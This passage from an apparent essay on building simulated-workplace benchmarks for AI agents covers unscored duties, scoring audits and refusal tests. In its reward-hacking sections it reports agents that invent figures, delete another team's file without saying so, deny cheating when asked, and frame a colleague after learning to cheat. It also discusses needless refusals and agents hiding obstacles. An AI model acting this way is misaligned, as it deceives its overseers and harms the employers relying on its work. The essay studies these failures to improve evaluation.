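A developer might reply that much of this list exists because of human limitations. People cover for a sick colleague because the colleague can't work, but a company can start another copy of an agent. Sportsmanship matters because people who complain make others miserable, and an agent that doesn't complain doesn't need to be trained in it. Borman and Motowidlo's fifth category, supporting the organisation's objectives, might even be undesirable in an agent whose job is to give the director a frank assessment.

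Unrequested help from software can also be a nuisance. Time limits how many favours a person can do, but an agent could send 200 offers of help in a morning, and people would have to read them. The agent might finish a report that a colleague wanted to write, or answer a question that someone had left open on purpose. Heiner and colleagues include tasks that reward an agent for doing only what is needed. An employer may reasonably prefer an agent that does its own work well and leaves favours to people.

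This reply is convincing for sportsmanship and enthusiasm, partly convincing for volunteering, and weaker for passing on information. If the agent reads the mailbox, it may be the only one in the office to have seen the supplier's remark about prices, in which case no human colleague can pass it on. The same problem arises with teaching newcomers if the agent is the only one who still uses the expenses system.

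It also matters whether the agent joins a team or replaces someone. Five assistants can go on helping people after an agent joins their team, but if the agent replaces the only assistant, the help that person gave stops unless someone else takes it on. The company may not notice the loss for months, because nobody had listed that help. Employers can decide that an agent doesn't have to give colleagues a particular kind of help, but they should first find out who was providing it.

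### Adding colleagues to the Akira episode

In NVIDIA's task of moving three leads from Akira to John, for example, a builder would have to make Akira able to answer the agent. A language model could play Akira and be given one private fact, that the second customer is about to sign and has asked not to change contacts. The agent would also need more than six tool-calling steps.

Akira's objection then raises a question of authority. The requester said that John is taking over all the leads. Akira may have no formal right to change that, but knows more about the customer than the requester does. The agent could reassign the first and third leads and ask the requester about the second. For this to work, the requester must also be able to reply, and should sometimes insist on the transfer so that the agent doesn't learn that whoever objects is always right.

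To test helping behaviour, an episode needs to give the agent a separate opportunity to help. For example, John could write during the episode to ask what Akira last discussed with a customer. The agent's assignment doesn't depend on answering, but the information is in the mailbox and takes a minute to find. In other episodes, John should ask for something he isn't allowed to see, or the agent should have urgent work that a favour would delay, so that the agent doesn't learn to help regardless of the consequences.

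The scoring program has to change too. It can still compare the customer records exactly. For the emails, a grader should check whether Akira, John and the requester each learned what they needed, and deduct marks for messages that contained nothing new to them. Salespeople should play Akira and John in a sample of episodes. If they ignore the agent's first email, or reply "fine" to a question with two parts, the simulated colleagues should sometimes do the same.

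## Checking what the score rewards

Letting Akira object to a transfer achieves little if the agent earns the same reward whether or not it acts on the objection. The fifth check compares what the work must leave for the next person with what the scoring program or rubric inspects. A reviewer can do much of this check by reading, without running an agent.

### The four-field record

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record for making the comparison. The table shows the record's four fields, filled in for a task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark.

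| Field | Question | Entry for the users.csv task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which kind of work does the task stand for? | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | What materials, tools and role does the agent have, and where in the workflow does it start? | A file of users, login details and an imitation of Amazon's cloud storage, starting from a written request |
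| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | A working script, and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
| Evaluated result | Which part of that does the score check? | The script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

For the first field, Hua and colleagues grouped O*NET's task statements into 18 kinds of work, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping. The label is useful because each kind of work has typical requirements. For example, a record should show where its contents came from and which of its fields have changed.

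The reviewer then looks for requirements in the third field that the fourth doesn't cover, and checks where each one came from. If the task's materials state the requirement, or the benchmark's makers claim to test it, the omission is an evaluation gap, a fault in the scoring. If the reviewer has only inferred the requirement from how such work usually goes, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the makers claimed, but it doesn't support broader conclusions about the job.

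One of GDPval's public tasks has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. It asks for a tool to assess the risk of giving federal grants to particular applicants. In a real office, somebody would have to sign off on the finished tool and file it, but neither the task nor OpenAI's claims mention these steps, so they are outside the scope. The task does say that the tool must work for every type of applicant, but none of the 54 points in its public rubric covers this requirement, which is an evaluation gap. An expert comparing two finished tools might still notice if one didn't work for some types of applicant.

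Applying the record takes some judgment. Two of the researchers applied it separately to three benchmark tasks and agreed fully on 7 of 12 entries and partly on the other 5.

When a benchmark claims to measure something it doesn't check, its makers can either add the check or narrow the claim. Only adding the check helps in training, because narrowing the claim leaves the reward unchanged. The rule also has no category for good conduct that lowers the score, such as the courtesy email to John, so a reviewer should list such cases separately.

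### Wrong data that passes every test

The users.csv task requires a Python script that uploads a list of users to a dated location in the imitation cloud storage. Hua and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solution and three altered versions of it. One uploaded five dummy users, another only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All four scripts passed all six tests. When the researchers added one check comparing the uploaded rows with users.csv, the original passed and the three altered scripts failed.

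They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks in the same part of the benchmark, looking for checks that compare the agent's output with its source. The tests check everything the source determines in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3, so an agent could alter data in 13 tasks and still pass. One of these tasks is to archive customer-support tickets. A script can pass all 14 tests without looking at the tickets, by uploading a spreadsheet with only column headings and reporting zero archived tickets.

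Eleven of the 13 faulty tasks produce a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 sound ones produce a single record or value. This is a bad sign for office simulations, since guest lists, expense tables and contact databases are all collections.

The audit covers a small part of one benchmark, and Hua and colleagues confirmed the fault by running altered scripts in only two tasks. The audit shows that wrong work can pass, but not that any agent submitted such work. NVIDIA's Workplace Assistant would catch alterations like these because it compares whole tables.

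### Why an unscored duty matters more in training

A test that omits a duty leaves the agent as it was, whereas training that omits a duty can make the agent neglect it.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the case of a worker whose employer can measure only some of the worker's duties. A bonus for a measured duty makes the worker put more effort into it. If the duties compete for time and attention, the worker puts less into the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may do less to encourage curiosity. When the neglected duties matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and rely on the worker's willingness to do some of everything.

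A toy case shows how large the loss can be. Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between a scored duty, which gets t, and an unscored duty, which gets u, and the work is worth √t + √u to the employer. This value is highest when extra effort adds the same amount on either duty, so 1/(2√t) = 1/(2√u) and t = u = ½. But if the reward is √t alone, the agent earns the most reward by putting all its effort into the scored duty, which lowers the work's value from √2 (about 1.41) to 1, a loss of about 29%.

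| Effort on the scored duty (t) | Reward (√t) | Value (√t + √u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward rises by 41 percent from the first row to the last, while the value falls by 29 percent. A developer who watched only the reward would think the agent had improved.

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because a model learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. A developer who can't score an essential duty well can score it roughly, train less on tasks where that duty competes with scored ones, or leave those tasks out.

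Some simulations impose a fixed budget. The episode with Akira's leads, for example, has a six-step limit, so each step used to check the finished records leaves one fewer for the reassignment.

### What limits the loss

In practice, an agent may never get near the bottom row of that table, for example because training stops early. The value falls by only 0.05 between t = 0.5 and t = 0.75, but by 0.37 between t = 0.75 and t = 1.

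Developers can also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's choices drift from the original model's. Suppose the agent in the toy case starts at t = ½ and the penalty is (t − ½)². The agent then does best at about t = 0.78, where the value is 1.35 instead of 1. But the penalty preserves an unscored duty only if the original model performed it. It also holds back useful changes, so some developers leave it out.

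Duties don't always compete, either. If training doubles what the agent can do, so that t + u = 2, the agent might spend 1.5 on the scored duty and 0.5 on the other. The value would be 1.93, up from 1.41, even though the unscored duty's share fell from half to a quarter. Jeong and Yoon's model, which got better at mathematics after training on business tasks, may have improved in this general way. Training also won't drive out an unscored duty that the agent must perform to earn its reward, such as looking up John's address.

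### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Software projects are a good place to look for unscored duties, because many have both automatic tests and people who decide which changes to accept. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with human judgments.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 submissions and judged that none was ready for the project to accept. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one got the main functionality wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The original developers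 had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with more suitable judges. Four maintainers, the people who accept or reject changes to a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Nearly all had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 percent counted as 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor code quality, some broke other code, and some failed to fix the original problem.

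METR favored the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. But it also put the agents at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark because of growing contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

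Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a test written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been the lesser issue in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found valid solutions to only one of those problems.

These results are good evidence that a test score can miss much of what a maintainer wants. They don't show that training on tests made the agents worse at documentation, since the agents may never have been good at it.

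### Invented figures and deleted files

An agent can also earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 human workers and four agent systems doing 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design, to see how agents reach their results.

An agent asked to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet had trouble reading the images, so it made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. When the researchers showed it a person's method, it read the bills one at a time and completed the task correctly. In another task, an agent couldn't extract numbers from the company reports it had received, so it searched for reports online instead. The researchers suggest that rewarding an agent merely for producing an output may reinforce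 fabrication during training, though they didn't test this.

Those agents are now old, and the study gives examples of fabrication but no rate. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

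How often agents cheated depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. A capable agent therefore need not cheat often, though even the lowest rate would mean about eight cheats in 1,000 similar tasks.

Unclear rules explain some of the reward hacking that such tests record. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess match would measure "your ability". The model used a chess program it found in the test environment in all 20 attempts. When a file defined the phrase as relying on the model's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Using the program was arguably fair under the original, ambiguous wording. But the model never disclosed in its final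 output that it had done so, and an employer would expect an assistant to mention it.

### Whether the habit spreads

Several experiments suggest that learning to exploit one badly scored exercise changes how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to override the program that checked their answers in one exercise. On a separate set of programming problems, they used a different trick, writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. One small model's rate of exploitation on those problems rose from 3 to 38 percent.

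Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether learning to cheat at programming affects a model's behavior elsewhere. They trained Llama 3.3, an older open model, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. After 24 training steps, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated situations. In one evaluation, the model acted as a trading assistant that could expand its own role by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague.

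The experiment had good controls. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it stayed lower when the researchers patched the tests. It also stayed low when the training instructions called cheating acceptable, although the model still cheated. Putting the same message in documents the model studied beforehand made the misconduct worse. The result shows that short training does not always protect against the problem, at least when the model gets hints.

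Models trained to have good character may still learn to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that such models learned to exploit coding tests when later reinforcement learning rewarded it.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too. On a new problem with no shared record, 70 percent of agents with this experience cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. Labelling the cheat as rejected gave only limited protection, because most agents still copied it.

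Much of this evidence comes from coding tasks with automatic tests, and some of the training experiments used small or old models, so it doesn't establish that an agent rewarded for a sloppy guest list will go on to frame a colleague. But developers take the risk seriously. After a series of security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misconduct this severe, and said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misconduct.

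### How the remedies fail

Builders can score how the agent worked as well as what it delivered. In the task with the scanned bills, a program could check that the agent opened every image. But the agent could open them all and still invent the figures. Scoring against a strict list of steps would also penalise good work done in an unexpected order.

Reading the full record of a run catches more, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to use software for this, though it warns that its own tool can miss cheating. One reason may be that agents seldom announce what they are doing. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that summaries of an agent's steps often just repeated the instruction, even when the agent had done something else. Asking the agent is no better. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security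 Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A builder can instead plant a shortcut whose use a program can reliably detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of programming tasks. The method measures how readily an agent takes a shortcut, but it won't reveal shortcuts the builder left by accident.

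A builder can also prohibit certain actions and have the scoring program fail any run that includes one, as ORGWorld's does. This works best when the builder knows what to forbid and can remove the opportunity to do it. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models copied existing solutions from a project's history, so it deleted the history that revealed them and protected the tests from tampering.

However, the list of prohibitions is never complete, and extending it can train the agent to look for exploits it doesn't cover. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in regulations and kept finding new ones as the researchers closed the old ones. They also learned to make their exploits sound compliant. Prohibitions also don't teach the agent what it should do. An agent that is forbidden to invent figures, for example, still has to learn to report a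 bill it can't read.

Expert graders can catch what a rubric omits, but they are inconsistent, as METR's maintainers were when judging changes that their own projects had already accepted. They may also miss invented figures in a tidy spreadsheet unless they check the bills. And there aren't enough of them for training. If a model made eight attempts at each of the 43,300 task instances that Jeong and Yoon used, and an expert spent ten minutes on each attempt, grading would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work for one person.

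Developers therefore use AI models as graders, which gives agents another way to game the score. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, examined during training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. An agent that does this may learn to produce what the grader rewards even where that differs from what the employer wants. A reasonable compromise is to check data exactly, use a model to grade the rest, and have experts review a random sample of high-scoring work, so that the builder can correct the score where the experts disagree with it.

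### Submitting bad work on purpose

A reviewer can also do what Hua and colleagues did with users.csv, which is to take a correct solution, change one thing at a time and run the scoring program on each version. In the episode with Akira's leads, the scoring rule would give these results:

| Altered run | Reward | Deserves to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only two of the three leads | 0 | No |
| Moves all three, then tells the requester there were five | 1 | No |
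| Moves all three and emails John about them | 0 | Yes |
| Guesses both email addresses correctly instead of looking them up | 1 | No |

The scoring program scores only the first one correctly. To fix the others, the builder would need to grade the written reply, allow relevant emails, and check the log for the two lookups. The log check should come first if the company's addresses follow a pattern, because guessing an address lets the agent skip two of the six steps, and training may well teach it to guess.

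## Testing the duties to check, refuse, escalate and report

Doing an administrative assistant's job properly sometimes means not carrying out a request. Suppose the director asks the assistant to send a job candidate's interview notes to Priya, a colleague on the hiring panel, but the panel list shows that Priya has withdrawn because the candidate is a relative. A good assistant holds the notes back, tells the director why and waits for an answer.

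In the episode with Akira's leads, an agent that leaves the records alone always scores zero, so the episode has no correct ending in which the task is left unfinished. The sixth check on a simulated workplace is whether any of its episodes has such an ending, because without one, training can only reward finishing the task.

### Prescribed and discretionary work

The psychologist Elliott Jaques, who studied pay at the Glacier Metal Company in London, divided every job into two parts. The prescribed part consists of the rules, methods and limits that leave the worker in no doubt about what to do. The discretionary part consists of the choices the manager leaves to the worker. An employer can require a receipt for every expense claim, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular receipt looks odd enough to query.

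Jaques measured the discretion in a job by the longest task a manager assigns without further supervision. Most simulated work involves little discretion by that measure, because few episodes cover more than a day. But the length of a task is a poor guide to judgment duties, since a pharmacist, for example, may have two minutes to decide about a suspicious prescription.

US labour law has its own test of independent judgment, which helps determine which office workers an employer can exempt from overtime pay. *Discretion and independent judgment*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the test. To meet it, a worker must compare possible courses of action and then act or decide, on matters of some significance. Skill in applying a manual doesn't count. High stakes alone aren't enough either, so a messenger who carries large sums of cash fails the test.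 A recommendation can count even if a superior may overrule it.

Following a long policy document correctly therefore doesn't show judgment in this sense. An agent may still be exercising judgment when a person approves its work. But the test is too narrow to define judgment duties. It excludes clerical and secretarial work, so the assistant's decision about Priya probably wouldn't count, even though the director would be right to expect it.

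### Three duties beside their task statements

For some occupations, laws and professional codes set out when a worker must stop or speak up. A builder can compare them with O*NET's task lists. Two Virginia careers sites reproduce the lists for the first two occupations below, in Transfer Virginia's *Pharmacists* and VAView's *Lawyers*. O*NET OnLine's *Accountants* gives the list for the third.

| Worker | Duty | Closest O*NET task statements |
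|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Refuse to fill a prescription for a controlled drug that they know has no proper medical basis | Review prescriptions for accuracy and suitability; dispense medications as prescribed |
| Lawyer for an organisation | Take serious lawbreaking to higher authority, if necessary to the board | Advise clients on legal rights and obligations |
| Accountant in a business | Respond to known or suspected illegality, usually by raising it with a superior | Collect data to detect fraud and non-compliance; report to management |

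The prescribing doctor has the main responsibility for a controlled drug, but under eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility". Both the pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription and the person who issued it face penalties. O*NET's list includes reviewing prescriptions, which is when a pharmacist would notice the problem, but refusing to fill one is not listed as a task. A builder could turn "review" and "dispense" into thousands of exercises without writing one in which the agent should refuse to fill the prescription.

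The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) applies when a lawyer knows that someone in the organisation is breaking the law, or a legal obligation to the organisation, in a way likely to injure it substantially. The lawyer must then refer the matter upward, unless they reasonably believe that the organisation's interest doesn't require it. If the highest authority won't deal with a clear violation of law, and the lawyer reasonably believes that it is reasonably certain to injure the organisation substantially, the lawyer may disclose what is necessary to prevent the injury. Lawyers the organisation hired to investigate the alleged violation or defend against it don't have this permission. A lawyer who believes they were fired for reporting must still make sure that the highest authority learns of the firing.

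Jurisdictions differ on disclosure to outsiders. The D.C. Bar says the District's version of the rule doesn't widen what a lawyer may reveal. Lawyers for public companies also have a fixed route for reporting inside the company, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, calls "up-the-ladder". They report first to the chief legal counsel or chief executive and then, if the response is inadequate, to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

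Accountants have a duty to act even when they only suspect that their employer is breaking the law. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, gives the example of a manufacturer that uses an AI tool to screen job applicants and illegally sells their data. A chief financial officer who overhears staff discussing this should find out more, raise it with the chief executive, and take steps to inform the board, start an investigation and repair the harm. Further action may include telling the authorities or resigning, but resigning does not replace the other steps.

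An accounts receivable clerk with the same suspicion has a smaller duty. The clerk should try to understand the matter and tell their immediate superior, or the next level up if the superior is involved. If a breach is imminent and would cause substantial harm, the clerk may report it directly to the authorities.

O*NET's list for accountants comes closest to the professional duty because it includes both finding fraud and reporting to management, but it doesn't cover what to do when the manager is committing the fraud.

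O*NET has these gaps because it describes what workers commonly do, and most lawyers may never report a client's executives to the board. Builders need a second source for these duties, such as professional codes, regulations or the employer's own policies. These sources also supply details that a rubric needs, including how sure the worker must be, whom to tell first, and whether a step is compulsory or merely allowed. Under a criterion that read "reports wrongdoing", a lawyer who told a newspaper would get the same credit as one who told the board.

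### Weighing, verifying and relaying

Some judgment duties arise in work that the agent does finish. A manager who turns other people's reports into a decision has to judge how far to trust them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this with RI-Bench, a benchmark they released in November. Eight models took senior roles in a total of 12,392 episodes based on the records of three real institutions:

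- To test weighing, one agent recommends whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, and a second makes the final decision. Three vague reviews argue against the conference's real decision, and one detailed review argues for it.
- To test verifying, an agent rules on a US Supreme Court case. One side's argument misstates a fact about the case's history, such as what the lower court held, while the record has the correct version.
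- To test relaying, an agent chairs a UK parliamentary committee and writes its report. Two witnesses each make a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted time period.

The judges adopted the planted error in 2.9 percent of rulings. Failures were much more common on the other duties. Depending on the model, the final decision followed the vague majority for 20 to 71 percent of papers, and reports omitted both limitations for 20 to 65 percent of the claims they cited. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate on both measures.

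The 71 percent figure is for GLM-5.3, and it overstates how much the reviews influenced the models overall. On average, the models went against the conference's real decision 31 percent of the time when they saw only the paper and 48 percent of the time when they also saw the vague reviews, an increase of 17 points. The increase was 47 points for GLM-5.3 and zero for Claude Opus 5.

Following the majority wasn't always a mistake, either. Two machine-learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers. They rated the lone dissenter's points accurate more often than the majority's, but mostly judged the majority's three reviews better grounded overall.

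The error rate in court may also be low because the cases are public, and a model may have remembered what the lower court decided instead of checking. The figures for dropped limitations depend on who reads the reports. When three people labelled a sample, the share of cited claims in which they found a loss ranged from 14 to 85 percent. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an employer would see the fault.

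Xie and colleagues also required every role to deliver a finished document. The conference chairs had to end with "accept" or "reject", and the judge had to name the winning side. None of them could send the matter back for another review or ask counsel to explain the discrepancy, as their human counterparts sometimes can.

### What a reminder changes

In half of the main episodes, Xie and colleagues added a short list of duties to the agent's instructions. One duty for conference chairs was to judge arguments by the quality of their evidence instead of counting votes. With the list, on average, 28 percent of decisions followed the vague majority, down from 48 percent, and 33 percent of cited claims lost both limitations, down from 47 percent. Judges repeated the planted error about as rarely as before, but they explicitly corrected it in 25 percent of rulings, up from 9 percent.

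The gains were uneven. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B omitted limitations as often with the reminder as without it. Under one annotator's reading of the labels, the benefits for correcting errors and keeping limitations disappeared.

The reminder helped agents distrust bad majorities, but it also led them to reject some good ones. In the control episodes, three detailed reviews supported the conference's real decision and a vague one opposed it. Agreement with that majority fell from 99 to 91 percent, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 99 to 84 percent.

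Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often majorities mislead. Suppose the conference's real decision is the right one, and let p be the share of papers with a misleading majority. The reminder gains 20 points on those papers and loses 8 points on the rest, so it breaks even when

0.20p = 0.08(1 − p), which gives p = 0.29.

If fewer than 29 percent of majorities are misleading, the reminder makes decisions worse on average. An employer who tested only the misleading cases would see a clear improvement and miss the decline in the other cases.

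### Missing files and confidential records

An agent that can't finish a task still has to report that it is stuck. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra did. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

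This result shows that staying within the rules and reporting problems are separate duties, and that an agent can improve at one while getting worse at the other. OpenAI's account doesn't establish the cause, but simulated workplaces could plausibly contribute, since WorkGenesis treats missing files as defects to remove and AutoBuddy-Bench fails an agent that stops to ask.

Confidentiality tests show a trade-off like the one in RI-Bench. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated customer-service and sales work, and included requests for information the agent should have kept private. Agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless their instructions mentioned it. Such instructions helped, but often lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Developers have since replaced those models, so the size of the problem may have changed a great deal, but tests still need to measure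 both effects.

### Matched pairs

A test that contains only improper requests rewards an agent that refuses everything. A matched pair avoids this by using two copies of an episode that differ in one fact, so that completing the task is right in one copy and wrong in the other.

The request about the interview notes can be tested in two versions. In the first, the panel list names Priya as a member, and the agent should send the notes. In the second, the same line records that Priya has withdrawn, and the agent should withhold the notes and tell the director. The request, the other files and the time limit stay the same.

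The evaluator then counts two kinds of error. A wrongful completion is sending the notes in the second copy, and a needless refusal is withholding them in the first. Four imaginary agents might get these results:

| Agent | Completes when it should | Completes when it shouldn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Always stops | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Careful | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
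| Very careful | 85% | 2% | 83 points |

The difference measures how well an agent tells the two situations apart, and an agent cannot raise it by always obeying or always refusing. The same calculation works roughly for RI-Bench, although its two sets of reviews differ in more than one respect. Without the reminder, agents sided with 99 percent of the good majorities and 48 percent of the misleading ones, a difference of 51 points. With the reminder, they sided with 91 percent of the good majorities and 28 percent of the misleading ones, a difference of 63 points, so they had become both more suspicious and better at telling the two apart.

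An employer also has to consider how often each situation comes up. If one request in 100 should not be completed, then in 1,000 requests the careful agent makes one wrongful completion and about 50 needless refusals, while the very careful agent makes 0.2 wrongful completions and about 149 needless refusals. The very careful agent therefore avoids 0.8 wrongful completions but adds 99 needless refusals, which is worthwhile only if one wrongful completion does more harm than about 124 needless refusals. Leaking interview notes may well do that much harm, but ordering unnecessary printer paper doesn't.

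Measuring rare mistakes requires many pairs. If an agent wrongly completes 4 of 40 tasks, the 95 percent interval for its true error rate runs from about 4 to 23 percent. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, an evaluator needs about 300 different pairs with no failures.

The details of the pairs affect whether the test measures judgment or something easier:

- The changed fact should be somewhere the worker would normally look, and the request shouldn't hint at it.
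- People who do the job should decide the right response to each copy without seeing the other. If they disagree, the pair is testing the builder's opinion.
- Some pairs need a third copy with an odd but harmless change, such as a new surname for Priya. Otherwise an agent could pass by stopping whenever anything looks unusual.
- Somebody must be able to answer the agent. In some episodes the director should have a good explanation, and in others the director should be the problem, so that the agent has to go to the next level up.
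- The score should cover the message as well as the inaction. Under NVIDIA's scoring rule, an agent that crashed at the start would earn full marks on a request that it should refuse, because the records would be unchanged.

An agent should not be trained only on pairs designed for testing. If half of its practice requests are improper, it may learn to expect trouble in half of its work. Training also needs plenty of ordinary requests. The builder should keep some kinds of improper request out of training to test whether the agent recognises a kind it has never met.

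### Rules and general values

Some people would leave agents few of these decisions by having the employer write down what the agent may do and having the agent hand everything else to a person. Rules are predictable, a reviewer can easily tell when an agent has broken one, and a manipulative customer can't argue them away. The person who takes over knows the history, can ask colleagues, and is accountable for the result. This arrangement may be all an employer needs for a task like issuing refunds below a fixed limit.

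A rule about hard cases only helps if the agent recognises that it has one. The request to send Priya the notes looks easy until the agent reads the panel list, and the models tested on KWBench often failed to recognise what kind of problem they faced. The agent can hand over more cases to be safe, but then people spend their day on needless referrals and may start approving them without reading them.

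Others would teach a model general values before it enters a simulated office. An honest and careful model would then report a missing file whether or not the rubric mentions it, much as a new employee brings honesty to the job instead of learning it from the task list. These values would also apply in situations that no builder foresaw, and many omissions from the simulation would matter less.

Jose and Stastny found that learning to cheat on coding tests made a model behave worse in unrelated situations. Broad dispositions therefore do carry over between settings, which is a good reason to rely on general values instead of simulating every duty. But a badly scored simulation can also damage dispositions that a model already has, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* found that training for good character didn't stop models from later learning to exploit tests. Developers therefore still need to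 consider what a simulation rewards, even if the model starts with good values.

A developer can find out whether a particular model keeps its values through training in the simulated workplace by running the same matched pairs before and after the training. The model has kept them if the difference in completion rates between the paired tasks stays the same. If that difference shrinks, the developer has to change the training, whatever the model learned beforehand.

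### The constitution and the Model Spec

Two of the largest developers have published how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, mostly favours judgment over fixed rules. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways an AI differs from such a person. Its examples of professional conduct include doing careful work that nobody will check, staying within one's authority, being honest about mistakes, and raising concerns while respecting the other person's decision. If Claude can't find a way to do a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it reported this than got around a safeguard, which Claude has sometimes done in real incidents.

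Anthropic also warns that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where the rule serves nobody may draw a broader lesson, such as that protecting itself matters more than helping the person it is talking to. Builders who train an agent to refuse by keyword run the same risk.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the developer who builds a product, and the developer's above the user's. When instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one generally prevails. The Spec also calls for agents to work within an agreed scope that covers which actions they may take, which side effects are acceptable, and when they must pause for approval. This is close to Jaques's idea of discretion within prescribed limits.

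OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis. OpenAI also expects its models to look past the literal wording of a request to what the person wants, and Anthropic also has a short list of things Claude must never do. Both want a model to say so when it declines part of a task, instead of quietly delivering something worse.

OpenAI and Anthropic also take nearly the same position on reporting wrongdoing to outsiders. OpenAI tells its models not to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct externally after exhausting other options. But it wants Claude to rule this out for now unless someone with the authority to approve it has done so, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such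 reports. Anthropic acknowledges that this departs from what an exemplary professional might do.

The caution is easy to defend because these models work at such a large scale. If a model read the mail of 10 million people and wrongly reported one in 100,000, it would accuse 100 innocent people, whereas a clerk who made the same error of judgment would accuse one.

Replacing the clerk with an agent leaves a gap in reporting. The clerk in IFAC's example may go straight to the authorities if an imminent breach would cause substantial harm, but an agent that follows either document would not do so on its own initiative. The agent could still refuse to take part and tell a superior. If the superior is the one selling the data, the agent needs someone else in the company to tell, and a builder can include that person in the simulation only if the employer has chosen one.

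## A worked audit of one job: customer service representative

Builders have simulated the customer service representative's job many times. One of these simulations, CoreCraft, which Surge AI introduced early in 2026, has unusually detailed public documentation. Comparing it with O*NET's entry for the occupation shows how the six checks work together and how much an outsider can learn from published papers alone.

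### CoreCraft and what training in it achieved

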